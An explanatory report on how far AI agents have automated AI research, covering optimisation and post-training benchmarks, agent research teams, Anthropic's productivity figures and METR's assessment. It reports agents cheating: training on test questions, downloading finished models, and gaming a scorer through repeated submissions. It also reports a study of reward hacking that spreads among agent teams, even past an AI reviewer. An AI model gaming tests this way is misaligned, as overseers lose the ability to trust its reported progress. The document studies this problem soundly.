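Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up.

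This is a large improvement in skill, but it doesn't mean Claude could make frontier training 52 times as fast. A program can speed up that much only if at least 98% of its original running time was avoidable. The code that trained Olmo 3 already ran at over 40% of the chips' maximum rate, so better code for the same arithmetic could make it at most about 2.4 times as fast.

Other tests also found smaller gains on code that experts had already tuned. In *KernelShift* (2026), the best agents wrote kernels up to 2.74 times as fast as those in a general-purpose library. Compared with six kernels that a vendor had specially optimised, the best agent's kernels averaged 0.70 times the speed, although two were faster.

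Such agents tend to improve quickly and then get stuck. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) describes a supervisor agent that works out why progress has stopped and gives the other agents new roles. With a larger budget, its team achieved an average speed-up of 1.21 times over one production kernel. Agents can therefore still speed up expert code, though by far less than 52 times.

### Training one model with another

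Training a useful model also requires good choices of data, methods and settings. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could make these choices. Each agent had internet access and ten hours on a single chip to improve a small language model's performance on one test. The model had only learned to predict text, and the agent had to find the data and write the training code itself.

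The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across seven tests and four small models. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. The developers' own finished versions scored 51.1%, but they were made by expert teams with thousands of hours of chip time.

The agents had an advantage because they could train a model for one test, while the developers needed a model that was good at many tasks. This helps explain how an agent got one of Google's small models to score 89% on a test of calling other programs correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Luck also mattered a great deal, as the models GPT-5.2 trained averaged 52.5% on the same test, with a standard deviation of about 41 points between runs.

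Agents have improved since March. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes November results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised that model's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing about 79% of the gap to the official version's 44.8%. The best agent in March closed about 36% of the gap across all four models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version of Qwen3-4B beat the official one at calling programs (93.5% to 84%) but scored far lower in creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%), which is harder to grade.

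Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions and by downloading a finished model instead of training their own. A self-improving system that did this would record progress it hadn't made. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) guards against this by also scoring models on tests kept out of the agent's environment.

These benchmarks mostly measure how well agents apply known methods. That skill may improve quickly, because researchers can now train models on it directly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates practice tasks for this purpose.

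### Whether agents have found better ways to learn

There is some evidence that agents can redesign a learning program instead of just running it faster. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra a small program that trains a language model in ten minutes on one chip. In each search, the agents had 100 experiments to reduce the program's use of one resource, such as text, while keeping the model's predictions good enough.

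The table compares the best results from Claude Opus 5 with those of an older automatic method that could adjust only a fixed list of settings. Each row comes from separate searches.

| Cost to reduce | Starting program | Adjusting settings only | Best agent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 50.3 million | 26.4 million | 13.2 million |
| Training text, in tokens | 399 million | 388 million | 152 million |
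| Training time | 600 seconds | 510 seconds | 210 seconds |
| Training memory | 44.0 GiB | 5.9 GiB | 0.4 GiB |

The required quality was slightly below the starting program's, which made it easier to reduce the text needed. Each experiment used the same random seed, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences. But luck could hardly explain a 62% reduction, and a program that reaches the same quality with so much less text is a better learner.

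Many of the agents' ideas resembled published research. To use fewer weights, for example, they had the model pass its data through the same layer several times, and found that each pass needed its own adjustment. Researchers had recently reached a similar conclusion. The agents had probably read a lot of machine learning research during training, so it is hard to tell how much they invented.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the ideas still helped in a longer run. A new search combined them into one program, which trained for an hour. With the same amount of computing, its training error was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the reference program, and its error on new text was about 2% lower at the same model size. This is encouraging, but an hour on one chip is tiny compared with the training of a large model.

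A year earlier, AlphaEvolve had redesigned a learning procedure for a different purpose. It rewrote much of a gradient-based program that searches for ways to multiply matrices, including how the program measured its errors and adjusted its numbers. The new version found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record.

AI can make existing training code much faster, especially when nobody has tuned it before. It can also find better learning methods for small models, but there is much less public evidence that those methods help the largest models.

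### A research project from start to finish

Agents at Anthropic took on a more open-ended problem, which was to train a strong model when the only available teacher is weaker. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small, older model to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. A larger model had to learn the task from these unreliable judgements. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

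(student's score − teacher's score)/(score of a student with correct answers − teacher's score)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 hours combined) at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap.

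One of the unusual ideas was to favour examples whose labels matched those of similar examples, with similarity based on the strong model's internal representations. This method then trained on only the best half of the data and recovered 75% of the gap.

People chose the problem and the measure, and also gave each agent a rough direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. One would expect this if copies of the same AI share the same biases.

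The 97% is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

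The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming problems that the agents had not used in their search. The best method worked on both, so cheating cannot explain all of its success. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for programming.

In the most important test, the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, but here it improved the score by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. The researchers suspect they extracted the model's initial opinions badly, so the method might still work. But this single test is the only published evidence on whether these results hold at that scale, and it gives little reason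 to assume they do.

### When the parts of the system are agents

A team of agents is also a complex adaptive system, because what one agent does can change what the others do. Its designers choose how the agents share work and whose results each agent sees, but they have to run the team to find out how it behaves.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents were told not to write code to fit particular tests, and to explain if they could not finish the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

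Both cases used the same weights and the same rule against cheating. A company that tested only single agents would have concluded that the model usually followed the rule.

Small details of the design had large effects. For example, some agents read a sentence saying that the system would mark code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Even with no teammate's work to look at, 30 of these 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had not read it. A programmer might easily have added the sentence as documentation, thinking it harmless.

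An AI reviewer used as a safeguard rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Agents could learn how to pass the faulty test even from a rejected cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheater in every network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

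The networks then moved on to a second problem, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on it. In a different experiment, though, each agent worked on two problems in one conversation. The cheating rate on the second problem was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat while working on the first, and 32% among the rest.

Group behaviour is partly predictable, however. Based on research on how people follow group norms, Vaid correctly expected agents to copy accepted cheats more than rejected ones. The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in another setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test,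 and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the experiments do not show how often cheating would start in ordinary work.

Teams that write training code could have the same problem, because they also rely on imperfect scores and share their results. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study posted their findings to a common forum, so a trick one agent found for raising its score could have reached the other eight. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

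## How much AI-written code has sped up AI development

How much an agent speeds up an AI company depends on how the staff use it and how much of their work it can't do, so an agent that beats experts on a benchmark may not make the company faster. Only the companies have the data to measure the speedup, and Anthropic has published a lot of it.

### Code written by Claude

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. This is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and it is probably a little low because the tracing has gaps and ordinary programs generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

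Code merged per engineer is a better guide to the speed of development than the share of code that AI writes. Claude could write all the code and save nobody any time if engineers spent as long explaining and checking it as they used to spend writing it. Code merged per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and then rose steeply.

| Quarter | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with the 2021–2024 level |
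|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |

Anthropic calls the second-quarter figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. By November, staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

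Self-reported speedups are weak evidence because people often misjudge their own speed, as METR's early-2025 developer trial showed. METR (2026) also thought an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. A randomised trial would be better, but has become hard to run. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that they could not reliably time developers who had several agents working at once.

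### The automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company produced it:

1. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower categories.
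2. Claude investigated how the staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
3. A separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

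The investigator and the judge were both copies of the model whose contribution they were rating, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to repeat the exercise. The steep rise may also be partly due to the cut-off between levels. If Claude's part in many similar tasks grew steadily, all of them could pass from "collaborative" to "led" within a few months.

The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26% of everyone's time and now takes none. If the rest still took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To double the pace of research, Claude would also have to save people a lot of time on the work they still lead.

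### Choosing the next step

Much of that work is deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude does this using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice.

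Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. In a control set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision resembled one set or the other, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestions more than half the time only if the researchers went wrong in at least 68% of their decisions.

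The control set makes it less likely that the judge simply preferred Claude's ideas, since it would then have preferred them in the control set too. The test may still overrate Claude's judgement, because the judge had the result of the researcher's failed detour but could only guess where Claude's suggestion would have led. The test is stronger evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that it is good.

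### From lines of code to research progress

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's useful output. Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) uses the approximation in its title to argue that the uplift at Anthropic is plausibly more than twofold.

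The simplest version of the model divides a researcher's work into code, *C*, and everything else, *N*, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If each accounts for half of the work, output is proportional to

*C*^½ × *N*^½

If *C* increases eightfold and *N* stays the same, output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes AI helps only with code, so the true increase could be larger.

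Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to

(researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, 2.8 times the output gives about 1.8 times the progress (2.8^0.55). Doubling progress would take about 3.5 times the output.

If code output reached 45 times the old level, the same arithmetic would give an uplift of √45, or about 6.7, and progress would be about 2.8 times as fast. But the result for such a large increase would depend much more on how well code can substitute for other work.

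The elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, is 1 in the simple version. If σ is lower, extra code without extra thinking is worth less, which reduces the uplift. But researchers would then have shifted their time away from coding, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding even more to produce the same amount of code. That frees more time for other work, which increases the uplift. These effects cancel for small changes in σ if code output has grown by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. A factor of eight is close enough that the uplift changes little, from 2.7 with σ at 0.5 to 2.9 with σ at 1.5.

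With 45 times as much code, the effects no longer cancel. The uplift is 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 9.6 if σ is 1.5. A σ of 0.5 would also require AI to make an hour of coding about 550 times as productive, which seems extreme even for an engineer who directs dozens of agents. A 45-fold increase in code would therefore suggest either that code was a fairly good substitute for other work or that engineers were merging a lot of code that did little for research.

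The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. But they may spend too much time directing agents, because they enjoy it or because their company likes to see a lot of code.

### Wordy and barely useful code

AI might use more lines than a person to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers worked both with and without AI, and the changes they made with it were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long (95% confidence interval). The sample was small and the models are now old. A better check would be to have an AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, and compare how much of each is left.

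Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the growth in Anthropic's output per engineer. AI already wrote most of the company's code in late 2025, when output per engineer was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models do not seem much wordier, so most of the later rise to 8 times must have another cause.

The other cause could be low-value code. When code takes little effort to produce, people ask for tools and charts that they would never have written by hand. If an engineer spends an hour getting an AI to write something that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the result is presumably worth at least an hour of the engineer's ordinary work, and so at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code that took 25 hours to write. But if much of the new code is near that minimum, counting lines greatly exaggerates the uplift.

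Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents for the second quarter, but stresses that others at METR disagree. One colleague, Nate Rush, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but gives more weight to these problems. If AI code were 1.5 times as wordy and half of it had almost no value, eight times the lines would be only about 2.7 times the useful code. The table shows how much such discounts change the results of the simple version of the model, for both the reported 8 times and the hypothetical 45 times.

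| Assumption about the new code | Uplift at 8 times the code | Progress | Uplift at 45 times the code | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good per line as the old code | 2.8 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 2.1 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 times as wordy, and half of it nearly worthless | 1.6 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Kwa had to infer progress from the amount of code, but METR later had a chance to measure it more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models.

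METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's description of this speedup, that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before.

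The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

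METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times what it was before.

The public can't check that guess. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to separate AI's contribution from everything else.

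There is some reason to trust METR's account anyway. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and could have gained from appearing to move fast, but its public statements were more cautious than METR's. In August, it said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the same report. The central estimate in that version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

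The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

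### What a doubled pace implies

If AI has doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, explains why in three steps.

Models improve both because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each accounted for half of past progress, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

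Researchers also need computing power to test methods. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need increasing help to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the uplift today is therefore about 10. To match that uplift without AI, each researcher would have to do everything, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast. Having ten times as many researchers would not be equivalent, because they would get in one another's way.

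That is close to the informal staff reports of about 12 but well above what Kwa's method gives. The simple version of Kwa's model implies that research progressed about 1.6 times as fast on average over the three quarters to June 2026, even if every line of new code was as good as the old. If better methods account for half of the improvement in models, the models would have improved only about 1.3 times as fast. METR found 1.9, though over a period that ran until October.

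AI may be saving researchers a lot of time on non-coding work, which Kwa's model leaves out. This fits the automation index, in which Claude collaborates on nearly everything. But part of the acceleration may have causes other than AI, or METR's figure may be too high. The range of plausible results is wide enough that all three explanations could be true.

### The sceptics' replies

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some experts saw AI as a mundane extension of the software tools researchers already used. Compilers and code libraries also saved researchers time without setting off an intelligence explosion. But if METR is even roughly right, what AI has done in a year would be remarkable for an ordinary software tool.

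Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks progress has accelerated, but accepts that the scores of public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, and they raised the estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, outsiders cannot test those models.

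Industry-wide totals can be misleading too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total grew faster as Anthropic came to make up more of it, even though neither company's growth had sped up. METR avoided this problem by comparing Anthropic with its own past.

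The objection METR takes most seriously is that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. The index is made of such tasks, and developers can train models directly on tasks of this kind. Progress on messier work could have sped up much less. This would matter less for AI research than for most jobs, since a lot of AI research consists of improving a measured score.

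Even people who study the question closely had low expectations. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. These low expectations make it unlikely that METR's colleagues in the field had persuaded one another to expect METR's figure, though they don't show that the figure is right.

### Shorter forecasts

METR's assessment quickly changed some prominent forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano has called for a pause until AI alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 2030. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also published new forecasts in response.

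The AI Futures Project had already shortened its forecasts once that year. In the spring, one of its forecasters moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Others reached similar dates by different methods. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reluctantly estimated from public information that there was at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*). Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, according to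 a naive extrapolation by Cotra.

These forecasts support one another less than one might expect from their number. Several were made in response to the same assessment of one company, and Todd's line is based on six months of ratings by Claude.

A doubled pace is also compatible with a process that levels off. In the small model of the self-improvement loop, where each gain leads to a further gain *r* times as large, people and AI together progress 1.9 times as fast as people alone when *r* is about 0.47. The loop can sustain itself only if *r* reaches 1, so the forecasters' case depends on *r* rising further as models improve. That is plausible because Claude's share of the work is growing quickly, but one year of faster progress can't establish it.

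### What holds research back now

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that human code review had become a bottleneck. Yet the amount of code merged per engineer still rose that quarter, from 5.8 to 8 times the old level. Anthropic has Claude check every proposed change, in addition to human review. It also uses automated systems to monitor its agents. These systems flag about 100,000 records of the agents' work for closer inspection each week, and people review about 50 of them. If the company relies more on such automatic checks, a shortage of reviewers may limit how well people understand its software more than how fast the software grows.

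Limited computing power appears to slow research without stopping it. If researchers work about ten times as fast but models improve only twice as fast, most of the gain is lost, and Cotra's calculation attributes much of that loss to the need for experiments. But the calculation assumes this need and does not measure it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

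Judgement is the clearest limit on how much AI can do alone, though AI still helps people work faster. Anthropic's staff still choose which problems matter and which results to trust, and they have more ideas than they can pursue. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".
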